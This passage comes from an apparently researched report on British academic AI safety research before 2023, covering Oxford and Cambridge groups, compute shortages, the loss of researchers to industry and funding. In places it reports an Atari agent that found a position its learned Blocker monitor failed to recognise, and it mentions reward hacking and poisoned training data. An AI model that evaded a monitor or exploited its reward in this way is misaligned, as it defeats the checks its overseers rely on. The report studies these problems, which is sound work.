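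This matters for learning human values because nobody has an exact model of how people turn their values into actions. Companies already train language models on people's comparisons of outputs, a kind of data that Skalse and colleagues also analysed. The work therefore addresses a problem relevant to frontier models, but there is no public evidence that any developer has changed its training because of these theorems.

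### Experiments led from FHI

Owain Evans, a researcher at FHI, led experimental work that needed little help from Oxford's departments. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether an agent could learn a task without making a single catastrophic mistake. They used Atari games and counted certain events as catastrophes, such as the agent shooting its own defences in Space Invaders.

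A person watched for about four and a half hours and blocked each catastrophic action. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person and take over. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner it reduced deaths about 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait to be killed in the top right corner, a position the Blocker failed to recognise. The agent had in effect searched for an adversarial example. Twenty minutes of correcting mislabelled training images reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

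The researchers also estimated how much human time the method would need:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The time would rise to about 110 days for an agent that had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, because it would attempt one only about every 100,000 observations. A safer agent therefore takes longer to supervise in this way. Roboticists still work on the problem. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) cites the FHI paper. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to intervene, with a person as backup.

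*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat popular falsehoods, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A model that imitates human text well may learn to reproduce this claim because people often write it.

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers chose 437 of these by testing candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" was truthful, and the researchers measured separately whether answers were informative.

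| | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (the largest GPT-3, with a helpful prompt) | 58% | 21% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |

Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. The questions' odd wording could have explained this, so Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on those versions, which supports the view that they had learned the falsehoods from people.

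The 58% is now a historical figure. The questions were chosen to be difficult for GPT-3, so it does not estimate how often the model misled its users. The human score came from one person who answered 250 questions with internet access. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a recent model may have been trained on them.

TruthfulQA was relevant to frontier models in all three senses. It was intended for large language models, it tested GPT-3, and developers soon used it. A later version of the paper includes results for models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Few other British papers from before 2023 have such clear evidence of use. But co-author Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI, which also gave Lin and Evans access to GPT-3. Lin and Evans listed only the University of Oxford as their address, so FHI's part in the paper is unclear from the byline.

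### Shared students and the Cambridge centres

Doctoral students carried ideas between FHI and OATML, Gal's group. Mindermann did his doctorate in OATML after working with Armstrong. Jan Brauner belonged to both at once. Sebastian Farquhar, another of Gal's students, worked with Carey and Everitt on training agents to ignore whatever they could gain by influencing sensitive variables, such as a user's opinions. The shared students also worked outside safety research. Brauner and Mindermann's best-known joint paper estimated which government measures had slowed the first wave of Covid-19.

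At Cambridge, CSER had fewer links with technical groups. Krueger's affiliation is the clearest link, and CSER's website also lists the 2023 paper on agentic systems that he co-wrote. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has a broader remit than existential risk, and it had partners at Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley.

The partnership with Imperial produced Animal-AI, a set of tests adapted from experiments on animals. A simulated agent has to find food in a small arena, for example by going around a transparent wall or remembering food that has rolled out of sight. In a 2019 competition, the organisers kept the exact tests secret, so entrants couldn't train their agents on them. Like the CoinRun experiment, Animal-AI tested agents in unfamiliar conditions, but it measured common sense in simple agents and is only indirectly connected with safety.

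### Where the questions and the skill came from

One view, which the dates support, is that the centres supplied questions that departments would not have asked. Armstrong and Mindermann were working on irrational preferences at FHI about five years before Skalse and Abate published on wrong models of behaviour, and both of Skalse's 2022 papers on reward learning cite that earlier work. Saunders and colleagues wanted to train Atari agents without any catastrophes, which was unusual because such agents normally die millions of times in training.

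The opposing view is that the questions would have remained philosophy without the departments' technical skill. This fits the papers by Abate and Wooldridge, who brought long experience of control theory and game theory. *TruthfulQA* and *Trial without Error* are exceptions, because they needed good experimental design more than specialised mathematics, and their outside co-authors came from OpenAI and Stanford.

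Both views leave out DeepMind, where the work on incentives began, and Berkeley. Stuart Russell helped to found inverse reinforcement learning at Berkeley, and a paper he co-wrote in 2000 already discussed its ambiguity. His later centre for alignment research was part of an ordinary university with a strong computing department, so a department could ask these questions if a senior academic wanted to.

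The Future of Humanity Institute seems to have been the main reason anyone at Oxford did technical machine learning safety research before 2023. This was changing by 2022, when Skalse and Abate's paper on wrong models of behaviour listed only the Department of Computer Science as its affiliation.

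## Shortage of computing power

Setting aside DeepMind and the existential-risk centres leaves few British papers from before 2023 that were meant to help with frontier models, and even fewer that studied one. One explanation is a shortage of computing power, or compute. The argument goes like this:

1. Research relevant to frontier models needed a lot of compute.
2. British universities did not have it.
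3. That is why they did so little of this research.

It is largely true that British universities lacked computing power before 2023, but only some kinds of safety research needed a lot of it.

### What British researchers had

Most machine learning runs on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) found that researchers in Britain had access to fewer than 1,000 A100s, Nvidia's leading GPU for most of 2020 to 2022. Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge, by then also a vice president at Google, chaired the panel.

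| System | A100s | How busy it was |
|---|---|---|
| Tursa, part of the DiRAC facility | 456 | DiRAC as a whole was 120% oversubscribed |
| Wilkes3, Cambridge | 320 | Cambridge's service had no free time for the next six months |
| Baskerville, Birmingham | 208 | 82% on average in 2022, with a peak of 96% |

The panel points out that anything above 80% is close to full in practice. Nearly half the chips were at DiRAC, which mainly serves theoretical science, so a machine learning group could not expect much time on them. Another system, JADE, had 504 GPUs of the previous generation. By comparison, OpenAI used 10,000 GPUs in 2020 and Meta used 21,400 A100s in 2022.

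The review also puts Britain's share of world computing capacity at 1.3% in November 2022. This figure is less relevant to AI because it comes from a ranking of general-purpose supercomputers. Britain's most powerful public machine, ARCHER2, ranked 28th and lacked the specialised chips that most AI work needs.

The count of A100s leaves out some computing power that university groups could use. About 42 universities and colleges paid for their own computing facilities. Researchers could also rent time from cloud companies, although some told the panel they could not afford it. Nvidia gave some university and health service researchers free time on its Cambridge-1 supercomputer. The panel says that nobody could rely on such arrangements in the long term.

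The Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Technopolis surveyed researchers about their computing needs in 2022. They did so for UKRI, according to Technopolis Group's *Review of Digital Research Infrastructure for AI* (2023). A law firm's summary, Gilbert + Tobin's *So you want to build a world leading AI leading economy*, reports that AI researchers typically relied on computers belonging to their own group or institution. Half of respondents said the available compute did not match their needs, and about half used commercial cloud services. But the invitation, CEDA's *Your current and future needs for AI* (2022), was open to anyone in universities or industry who was developing or applying AI. Respondents were self-selected, and many probably used AI as a tool in another science, so the survey is weak evidence about safety researchers in particular.

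The most direct evidence of a shortage at a safety group comes from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's grantmakers, who gave David Krueger at Cambridge $200,000 for computing equipment in February 2021. They noted that his lab seemed to have fewer than two GPUs per member, none of them state-of-the-art. The grantmakers were explaining their own grant, and the group was only just forming, but the size of the grant is still informative because it was roughly the launch price of one Nvidia server with eight A100s.

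### Training GPT-3 on British chips

OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb, that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, gives almost the same answer for GPT-3's 175 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens.

The time this takes depends on the number of chips and their speed:

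time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved)

An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic normally used for training. Large training runs lose time moving data between chips, so 40% of the peak is a reasonable assumption. A thousand A100s would then take about 29 days. Two A100s, slightly more than each member of Krueger's group had, would take about 40 years.

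Both results are optimistic. The first assumes that all 1,000 chips are in one machine with fast connections, whereas Britain's were at three sites. It also assumes that nothing breaks and that the engineers choose the right settings without trial runs. The second ignores memory. GPT-3's weights alone fill about 350 gigabytes, and two A100s hold at most 160, so the pair could not train the model at all. By 2022, leading models also needed more computing power. The same calculation for Google's PaLM, which was trained on 780 billion tokens, gives nearly eight months on 1,000 chips.

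No British university group could have trained a frontier model with its own equipment, though a national project might have come close. According to the UK government's review, French researchers trained the language model BLOOM, which is about the size of GPT-3, on 384 A100s in four months. Tursa was the only machine in Britain with that many, and training a similar model would have taken up most of it. The Turing Institute had been planning a national language model, but according to the review, such models were out of reach for British researchers.

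British academics occasionally got compute on this scale from abroad. A group from Imperial and DeepMind, working on the quantum physics of molecules, received 850,000 GPU-hours on a German supercomputer that also used A100s. That is more than the roughly 700,000 GPU-hours that GPT-3 would have needed by the calculation above. According to the review, the work would have been impossible on British public machines. The shortage in Britain therefore did not always stop a British project, although winning so much time required a strong scientific case, and DeepMind's involvement may have helped.

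### What the research needed

Hardly any safety research involves training a frontier model from scratch. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, was among the most influential alignment work of the period, and its fine-tuning, or further training, took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI reported in 2022 that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). Fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days on examples of good answers and 60 on rewards learned from people's preferences.

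A server with eight A100s, the kind Krueger's grant could have bought, does almost exactly one quadrillion operations a second (one petaflop/s) when running at 40% of its peak. The number of petaflop/s-days is therefore also the number of days the work would take on that server.

| Work on a model of GPT-3's size | Time on eight A100s |
|---|---|
| Training it from scratch | 10 years |
| Fine-tuning it with rewards learned from people's preferences | 60 days |
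| Fine-tuning it on examples of good answers | 5 days |
| Asking it the 817 questions in TruthfulQA | A few minutes |
| Proving a theorem about rewards | None |

The estimate for *TruthfulQA* assumes 500 tokens per question, including the prompt and answer. Real systems generate text less efficiently than they train, so the true time might be an hour, which is still far less than ten years.

The fine-tuning figures do not account for memory. The usual method stores about 16 bytes per weight during training, so fine-tuning GPT-3 would take about 35 of the 80 GB A100s to hold everything in memory. A research group could use that many for a few days on a national supercomputer, if it could get a place in the queue, but could not house them in its own office.

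Nearly all the British projects described so far needed little compute. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on reward hacking needed none, and neither did Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about irrational preferences or the diagrams of agents' incentives. Huang and colleagues ran their verification experiments on a laptop. The Cambridge attacks on commercial translators and toxicity detectors mostly used the companies' own computers, because the researchers only had to send text and read the replies. Lin and colleagues also used OpenAI's computers to fine-tune a smaller version of GPT-3 to judge whether answers were true.

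This list may prove nothing, since researchers with few GPUs choose projects that need few GPUs. A student who would have liked to study how deception develops as a language model trains might have picked a problem about image classifiers instead, and nobody would have recorded the change. The UK government's panel similarly says that high cloud costs led researchers to take on less ambitious problems.

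British universities certainly lacked the computing power for some potentially important work. The CoinRun experiment depended on training agents repeatedly with the coin in different places, and doing the same with a model of GPT-3's size would have required a full training run for each version. An ensemble would also need a full training run for each of its networks. But more computing power would have made little difference in verification, because in the worst case a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more unstable units.

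If compute had been the main obstacle because students avoided projects that needed a lot of it, many academics who cared about frontier models should have chosen projects that needed little, such as theorems, small demonstrations and tests that needed only GPT-3's outputs. A few did, but mostly in Krueger's group or in partnership with FHI. Departments with dozens of machine learning researchers produced very little of this work. It needed less compute than the image classifiers they were already training, so a shortage of GPUs seems unlikely to explain why they produced so little.

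### Access to the models themselves

Nobody outside OpenAI could examine the inside of GPT-3, however much computing power they had, because OpenAI did not release the weights. From 2020 it allowed selected users to send the model text and read its replies, and it opened this service more widely in late 2021. Academics with access could test the model's answers but could not train a probe on its activations or switch off an attention head. Google did not release PaLM's weights either.

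Open models on this scale arrived only near the end of the period. A group of volunteers released GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, in June 2021. In May 2022 Meta began offering researchers a version of OPT with 175 billion weights on request, and anyone could download BLOOM that July. A shortage of chips then limited work on the largest open models more than access to the weights did. BLOOM's weights fill about 350 gigabytes, so holding them takes at least five of the larger A100s. The largest version of OPT that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar used in their work on semantic entropy has 30 billion weights and fits on one.

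For models as large as GPT-3, lack of access to the weights was a bigger obstacle than lack of compute until the middle of 2022, after which compute mattered more. For smaller models, neither was much of an obstacle to a group with a few good GPUs.

*Future of compute review*, a submission to the review by a group of AI governance experts, asked for more compute for academics, especially those working on safety, security and beneficial uses of AI. It also suggested giving academics access to trained models through online services. Heim and Anderljung, in *UK Future of Compute Review Call for Evidence GovAI Response*, recommended enabling researchers outside the companies to scrutinise models built with large amounts of compute. After the review appeared, GovAI (2023) again recommended giving academics access to large trained models to narrow the gap with industry. These recommendations came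 from people who work on policy, who did not measure how much research either remedy would produce. But access to an existing model is far cheaper to provide than the compute to build another one.

### American universities had the same problem

American academics had more public compute than British ones, but far less than AI companies had. According to the UK government's review, Perlmutter, an American public supercomputer that AI researchers shared with other scientists, had 6,000 A100 GPUs. The review also cites Anthropic's suggestion that the American public sector would need about 100,000 leading GPUs to compete with private laboratories.

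The gap remained wide even after the American government began a pilot of a national AI research resource. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's contributors offered computing equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, the chip that followed the A100. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* compares this with Meta's plan to buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. Most of the pilot's capacity came from one supercomputer, Summit, which the pilot's projects could use for only part of the time.

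American academics still found ways to study large language models. In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley, published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which showed that a program could often predict from a model's internal activations whether a statement was true, without learning from any correct answers. They intended the method for models that might say false things, including models more capable than the people checking them. The largest models they used were openly available and had about 11 billion weights, few enough to run on a single A100. An Oxford or Cambridge group with one good server could have done the same experiment.

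A shortage of computing power in both Britain and the United States can help explain why universities did less of this work than companies, but it doesn't explain well why British computing departments did less than Berkeley, unless the shortage was much worse for an ordinary research group in Britain. National totals of computing power don't show whether this was so, because American universities also had many more researchers sharing their machines.

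In a survey by CSET, more AI researchers named talent than compute as important to a project's success, and talent also did more to limit which projects they took on. This suggests that compute was not most researchers' main problem. Academics spent less money on compute than researchers in industry but reported using similar amounts of hardware. The survey covers AI research in general, and some of those who most wanted compute may already have left for companies that had it. Even so, its results fit the evidence given to the British panel, whose contributors raised the lack of people with the skills to use compute more often than any other issue. A typical British safety group, made up mainly of doctoral students, would have struggled to run a thousand GPUs even if it had been given access to them.

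### The machines that came later

The review recommended a national AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 leading chips by the summer of 2023. The government built a larger one, but it took longer. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, updated in June 2026, the resource consists of Isambard-AI at Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn at Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. At 40% of its peak speed, Isambard-AI could do the arithmetic needed to train GPT-3 in less than two days.

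Each university group gets only a share of the machine. The resource's introductory route offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, equivalent to continuous use of four or five chips. A route for more ambitious projects, which closed to applications in January 2026, offered up to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. Training GPT-3 on Isambard-AI would take about 220,000 GPU-hours, but OpenAI's preference-based fine-tuning of GPT-3 would take only about 3,600, less than half the introductory allowance. Academics can now apply for enough time to run experiments that would have occupied a whole server for months before 2023.

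The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) described public research systems as routinely oversubscribed and said that most would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. The government promised to increase the AI Research Resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion.

It is less clear how much of this computing time has gone to safety researchers at universities. The access rules have no route for safety research, and the government gives healthcare and clean energy as examples of fields that benefit. The roadmap does guarantee dedicated compute to the AI Security Institute, so academics who work with the institute may get time more easily than colleagues who apply from their departments.

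## Loss of staff and graduates to industry

A shortage of people may have held British researchers back more than a shortage of compute. British universities trained many talented people in the 2010s but lost many of them to technology companies, which might explain why so few academics worked on the safety of frontier models. But nearly all the evidence covers AI as a whole, so it doesn't show whether safety research lost a larger share of its people than other areas of AI did.

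### Four kinds of loss

Newspapers usually call all of this a brain drain, but the cost to a university depends on who leaves and how completely.

| Movement | What the university loses | What it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| A professor leaves outright | Supervision, teaching and often a whole line of research | Former students who continue the work |
| A professor takes a joint appointment | Part of the professor's time, and perhaps some independence | Supervision, and a route to a company's data and computers |
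| A doctoral student leaves, before or after finishing | A possible future lecturer, and someone who knows how the project's code works | The papers, and the thesis if there is one |
| A graduate never considers academia | A possible doctoral student | Nothing beyond the fees |

A professor's departure usually does the most damage. For example, most of the 24 doctoral students in Gal's group at Oxford would have needed a new supervisor if he had left the university entirely. Graduates who go straight to a company are the hardest to study, because researchers usually trace people through publications and these graduates often have none.

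Several of the best-known British academics, including Ghahramani and Rocktäschel, took joint appointments with companies. Ghahramani joined Uber in March 2017 and later Google, and Rocktäschel joined DeepMind. *Big tech firms' AI hiring frenzy leads to brain drain* (Sample, 2017), a *Guardian* article, names three more professors who had taken posts at DeepMind: Murray Shanahan of Imperial, and Yee Whye Teh and Andrew Zisserman of Oxford. It doesn't say which of them kept their university jobs, so it gives little indication of how much teaching and supervision the universities lost.

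The same article reports a more complete loss at Sheffield, where Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, had moved his research group to Amazon in Cambridge. Lawrence returned to academia in 2019, but to the University of Cambridge rather than Sheffield.

### Counting the people who left

The British counts are small and rough. According to Business Insider's *Oxford and Cambridge are losing AI researchers to DeepMind* (2016), LinkedIn profiles showed that more than a dozen AI researchers had left the two universities for DeepMind in the previous couple of years. People write their own LinkedIn profiles, and some don't have one, so the true number was probably higher. But DeepMind had grown from 100 people to around 250 since Google bought it, and a dozen is about a twelfth of that increase. The article has no figures for earlier years or for researchers who stayed.

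Some of these people moved together. Nando de Freitas, Edward Grefenstette and Karl Hermann founded Dark Blue Labs, an Oxford spin-out that Google bought for DeepMind in 2014. Vice reported that the team from Vision Factory, another Oxford spin-out, also joined DeepMind. A purchase like this can take several specialists in one subject from a department at once, which does more harm than losing the same number of people from across a university.

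In 2018 the *Telegraph* looked at 150 people who had taken postgraduate degrees or held research posts at Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial, UCL and Oxford Brookes. About a third of those who had left were working at Silicon Valley technology firms. More than a tenth had gone to North American universities, nearly a tenth to smaller American companies, and one in seven to British start-ups.

Hellard's *Britain's tech talent is facing an AI brain drain* reports the survey as finding that a third of the specialists who had left the country were at Silicon Valley firms. The *Telegraph*'s own wording, as it appears in Slashdot's *Britain Faces an AI Brain Drain as Tech Giants Raid Top Universities*, refers instead to people who had left "the UK's top institutions". Someone who moved from UCL to DeepMind's office at King's Cross had left a university but not Britain, and the newspaper may well have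 counted Google's London staff as working for a Silicon Valley firm. The figures therefore can't show how many people emigrated.

With 150 people chosen at random, a share of one-third would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The *Telegraph* probably did not have a complete list of former researchers to choose from, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Pay and other reasons to leave

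The best British evidence on pay comes from the *Guardian*'s confidential survey of universities in the Russell Group, an association of large research universities. It covered institutions strong in computing and AI, including Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh, UCL and Imperial. Sample reports that scores of scientists had left university posts or turned them down for salaries two to five times higher. Some of the best younger researchers took jobs paying between £80,000 and £200,000. If both ranges describe the same people, they would have earned about £40,000 at a university, which is plausible for an experienced postdoc.

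Only a minority received these offers. The average salary for a machine learning engineer in Britain was £54,366, according to the job site Indeed. The survey also has weaknesses. The respondents were anonymous, Sample doesn't say how many universities replied, and a university that wants more money for salaries has a reason to emphasise its losses. The total also combines people who left with people who never came, although the two affect a department differently.

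American data are much better. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau records of their employment and earnings. In 2015 prices, the earnings of the top 1% changed as follows.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |

The gap grew from about $0.3 million a year to about $1.5 million. But most people who leave a university don't become stars. The earnings of researchers who moved permanently to industry rose by 63% relative to those of similar people who changed jobs within academia. This is well below the doubling at the bottom of the *Guardian*'s range. It is hard to say whether the difference comes from the country or from the newspaper's focus on the most sought-after people.

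*AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports salaries for new graduates ranging from high six figures to seven figures in dollars. These offers came after the release of ChatGPT, so they can't explain what British academics did before 2023.

Besides money, companies could offer computers and data that universities told the *Guardian* they lacked. Companies could also make a move more attractive by letting scientists continue to publish. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites research showing that jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. DeepMind let its staff publish openly, so an Oxford postdoc could move there without giving up an academic reputation.

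### Younger researchers and what they stopped publishing

The universities in the *Guardian*'s survey said the drain was often worst among early-career researchers. One senior academic feared a "missing generation" of teachers. At a seminar covered by Research Professional News, David Hogg of Leeds said he found it difficult to advise postdocs to stay when they had offers of top salaries. Maja Pantic of Imperial asked who would teach doctoral and master's students if all the academics went to big companies.

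Larger studies support the claim about age. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used conference papers and online career profiles to follow about 150,000 computer scientists worldwide. The share of those with doctorates who were in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% in 2005 to 47% in 2020, while the share who joined one of six large technology companies rose from 5% to 11%. In AI alone, the share of new doctorates who took jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, according to a Stanford report cited in The Economist's *The AI brain drain affecting big tech such as Meta*. Neither study gives separate figures for Britain, which supplied between 3% and 6% of the people in the larger dataset.

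Miserocchi and colleagues also tested whether a successful paper makes its authors more likely to leave academia. ICLR, a major machine learning conference, publishes the reviews of the papers it rejects as well as those it accepts, so they could compare first-time authors whose papers had similar scores but different outcomes. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by two to six percentage points over the following one to three years, and the effect was largest for students and postdocs.

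*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers most likely to move to industry were young, highly cited and at leading institutions. Schneier and Sanders quote an estimate from the study's model that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than those ten years in with average citations. This ratio compares two very different groups and doesn't show how common moves were. It would be 100 if the chances were 5% and 0.05%, or 0.5% and 0.005%.

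Researchers who left published much less. Akcigit and colleagues found that leavers wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained over six times as many patents. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six companies with people who took academic posts leading to a permanent job. Five years later, the company group's output was about 57% lower relative to the academics'. The fall was 46% for AI papers and 65% for papers in other areas of computer science. The figure for other areas may be the better guide for British work on verification and security, much of which belongs to them.

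The studies disagree about the quality of the work researchers published after moving to industry. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that it tended to be less novel and to have less impact than their earlier work. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the largest companies produced more highly cited papers in AI but fewer in the rest of computer science. Researchers may also publish less without doing less research, since a company may use a safety method without publishing it. Academics and students elsewhere then can't build on the method.

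### Did safety lose more than other subjects?

If safety researchers were no more likely than other AI researchers to leave for industry, departures can explain why universities produced less research of every kind, but not why so little of it was about safety. For example, if a country has 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 20 work on safety, and a fifth of them leave, including 4 of the 20, then 800 remain and 16 of those work on safety, which is still 2%.

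Suppose that 20 of 1,000 researchers work on safety, and that half of them leave for industry but only a fifth of the others do. That leaves 10 safety researchers among 794, or about 1.3%. Losing half of them is serious, but they were only 2% of researchers to begin with. Departures to industry could explain the near-absence of frontier safety research only if almost everyone interested in it had left, or if the pull of industry stopped many people from starting.

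Estimates of missing papers lead to a similar conclusion. Miserocchi and colleagues calculate that about 1,050 more AI papers a year would appear worldwide if the people who joined the six companies had taken academic posts instead. They warn that this figure could be too high or too low, because they can't be sure how much those people would have published. Applying ETO's shares of 2% for safety and 4% for Britain, about 21 of the missing papers each year would be on safety, and fewer than one of those would be British. ETO counted roughly 400 British safety articles a year between 2019 and 2024, so the British loss would be small even if the estimate were ten times too low. This assumes that the people who left would have worked on safety as often as everyone else.

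Companies competed hardest for people who could train large neural networks, and universities needed the same skills to study frontier models. People who worked on logic or control theory were probably easier to keep, which fits the strength of British departments in verification and robotics. Researchers worried about the most capable systems also had a reason to join a company, since for much of the period only staff at the companies that built those systems could examine their internals.

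Nur Ahmed, who studies industry's influence on AI research, told MIT Sloan that the move of researchers to industry leaves fewer academics to train the next generation, and that companies increasingly set the research agenda through their benchmarks. When a subject has only one or two supervisors at each university, a single departure can mean that students there can no longer choose a project in it.

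Others are more concerned about independence. Schneier and Sanders argue that the outflow threatens the independent critique universities provide. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026) goes further, claiming that there is already evidence of an effect on what safety researchers investigate and describing pressure to scale back activities that might slow the development of more powerful models. A critic employed by a company may well face such pressure, but this concerns what people study after they move and doesn't show how many safety researchers the universities lost.

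The named British cases give little evidence that safety researchers were especially likely to leave before 2017. Business Insider's article describes none of the departing researchers it names as a safety researcher, and their subjects included computer vision, large-scale machine learning and computational neuroscience. Stephen Cave, director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, did, however, tell Business Insider that people would express great interest in a research project and then be "snapped up". His example of work that companies were unlikely to do was philosophical, a map of the possible kinds of intelligence.

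American universities, including Berkeley, also lost people to industry. According to Akcigit and colleagues, the share of American AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Berkeley still built a group working on alignment, so losses to industry can't by themselves explain why the computing departments at Oxford and Cambridge did less.

### Research that moved across London

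One could argue that the loss did safety no harm, because graduates took what they had learned into companies' safety teams, many of them in London. DeepMind's presence there made this easier than if everyone had moved to California. According to Vice, DeepMind's staff insisted on staying in London as a condition of Google's purchase. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) notes that AI researchers often stay in the country where they took their degree.

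Some careers fit this account. Sebastian Farquhar, who worked with Gal on uncertainty and semantic entropy, later joined Google DeepMind to work on alignment. Others applied university methods to different kinds of safety. Alex Kendall, whose work on vision networks at Cambridge distinguished uncertainty caused by limited knowledge from uncertainty caused by noisy data, co-founded Wayve, a London company that develops self-driving cars.

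A background in safety-related research didn't always lead to a safety job. Karen Simonyan, first author on Oxford's 2013 paper on saliency maps, joined DeepMind with Vision Factory and co-authored its work on playing board games and generating speech. By late 2017 DeepMind had about 200 researchers, drawn heavily from Oxford and UCL, and most of its work was on making systems more capable. If the typical graduate joined one of those projects, the universities may have contributed more to the capabilities of frontier models than to their safety. Nobody seems to have counted how many graduates of British universities joined safety teams rather than capabilities teams.

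Companies also supported universities. By 2016 DeepMind was sponsoring students, departments and doctoral programmes, and its employees taught at Oxford and UCL. It endowed the Cambridge chair in machine learning that brought Lawrence back from Amazon, and paid for chairs at Oxford and UCL. An endowed chair replaces a lost professor better than a short-term grant does, because it creates a lasting post with time to supervise students. However, none of these chairs was specifically for safety, so a university could fill one with an excellent scientist who had no interest in the subject.

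Universities and companies also continued to do research together, as in the papers on agents' incentives and goal misgeneralization. Knowledge therefore moved in both directions, at least while companies were willing to publish.

The argument therefore holds better for safety research as a whole than for universities. A graduate who does the same research at DeepMind instead of UCL may contribute just as much to the field, but a count that excludes DeepMind will miss the resulting paper. British universities look weaker partly because such a count excludes the employer that hired many of their best students, though how much weaker is unknown. Even so, the departures left prospective students with fewer supervisors to choose from.

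### Academics in the AI Security Institute

After 2022, some academics took jobs in government rather than industry. Gal became research director of what is now the AI Security Institute while keeping his post at Oxford, and Krueger worked for its predecessor for a few months. Chatham House says the institute attracts leading AI thinkers to the public sector.

A professor who runs a government research programme has less time for students, as does one with a joint appointment at a company. But the institute doesn't sell models, so its staff can more easily publish unwelcome findings about them. It can also test models before release, which university departments can rarely do alone.

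This allowed work such as the 2025 study of poisoned training data, which the institute's researchers did with Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and academics including Gal. Gal's earlier work on uncertainty had mostly used networks small enough for a university to train.

These moves came too late to affect research before 2023, but they are some evidence of what shaped it. At least a few academics with the right skills had stayed in British departments throughout the hiring boom, and they switched to working on large language models within months of the government offering them jobs, money and access.

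## Funding, academic incentives and attitudes to advanced AI

If some academics could switch to language models within months in 2023, they could perhaps have switched earlier. This suggests that little British work was aimed at advanced AI also because few academics wanted to do it and their careers gave them little reason to, even though they could have done more with the people and computers they had.

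The explanation combines four claims:

- Funders did not pay for research on advanced AI.
- Reviewers did not want to publish it.
- Supervisors did not offer it to their students.
- Most academics did not think it was a serious or urgent subject.

A student needs money, a supervisor and publishable results, so a single refusal could stop a project. But if most academics had no interest in the subject, few would have learned what funders and reviewers thought of it.

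### What public funders paid for

Public funders spent substantial sums on trustworthy AI before 2023, even without the £33 million programme on autonomous systems.

| Award | Public funding | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and Trusted AI doctoral centre, King's and Imperial (2019) | A share of £100 million for AI doctoral centres | Train about 65 students in model-based AI |
| Turing AI Fellowships (2019–2021) | £46 million for 25 fellows | Attract, keep and develop leading AI researchers |
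| Kwiatkowska's European Research Council grant (2018 competition) | €2.4 million over five years | Guarantee safety, robustness and fairness in decisions based on machine learning |
| Lomuscio's chair (2018) | £1.3 million over ten years | Verify autonomous systems and AI |

The doctoral centre came closest to a national programme in AI safety. King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019) explains that model-based AI uses an explicit language to describe a system and its behaviour, so that people can prove a solution is safe. Nobody can describe a large language model in this way. King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* (2019) defines a system as safe "when we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour". It raises concerns about "current AI technologies", giving self-driving cars and image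 recognition as examples.

The Turing AI Fellowships covered the whole of AI. The UK Government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* lists every fellow and project. Six of the 25 fellows who held awards by the end of 2021 had "safe", "robust" or "trustworthy" in their project titles. Wooldridge's project, one of the six, was about simulating markets and other systems with many interacting agents. None of the 25 titles mentions large language models or general-purpose AI.

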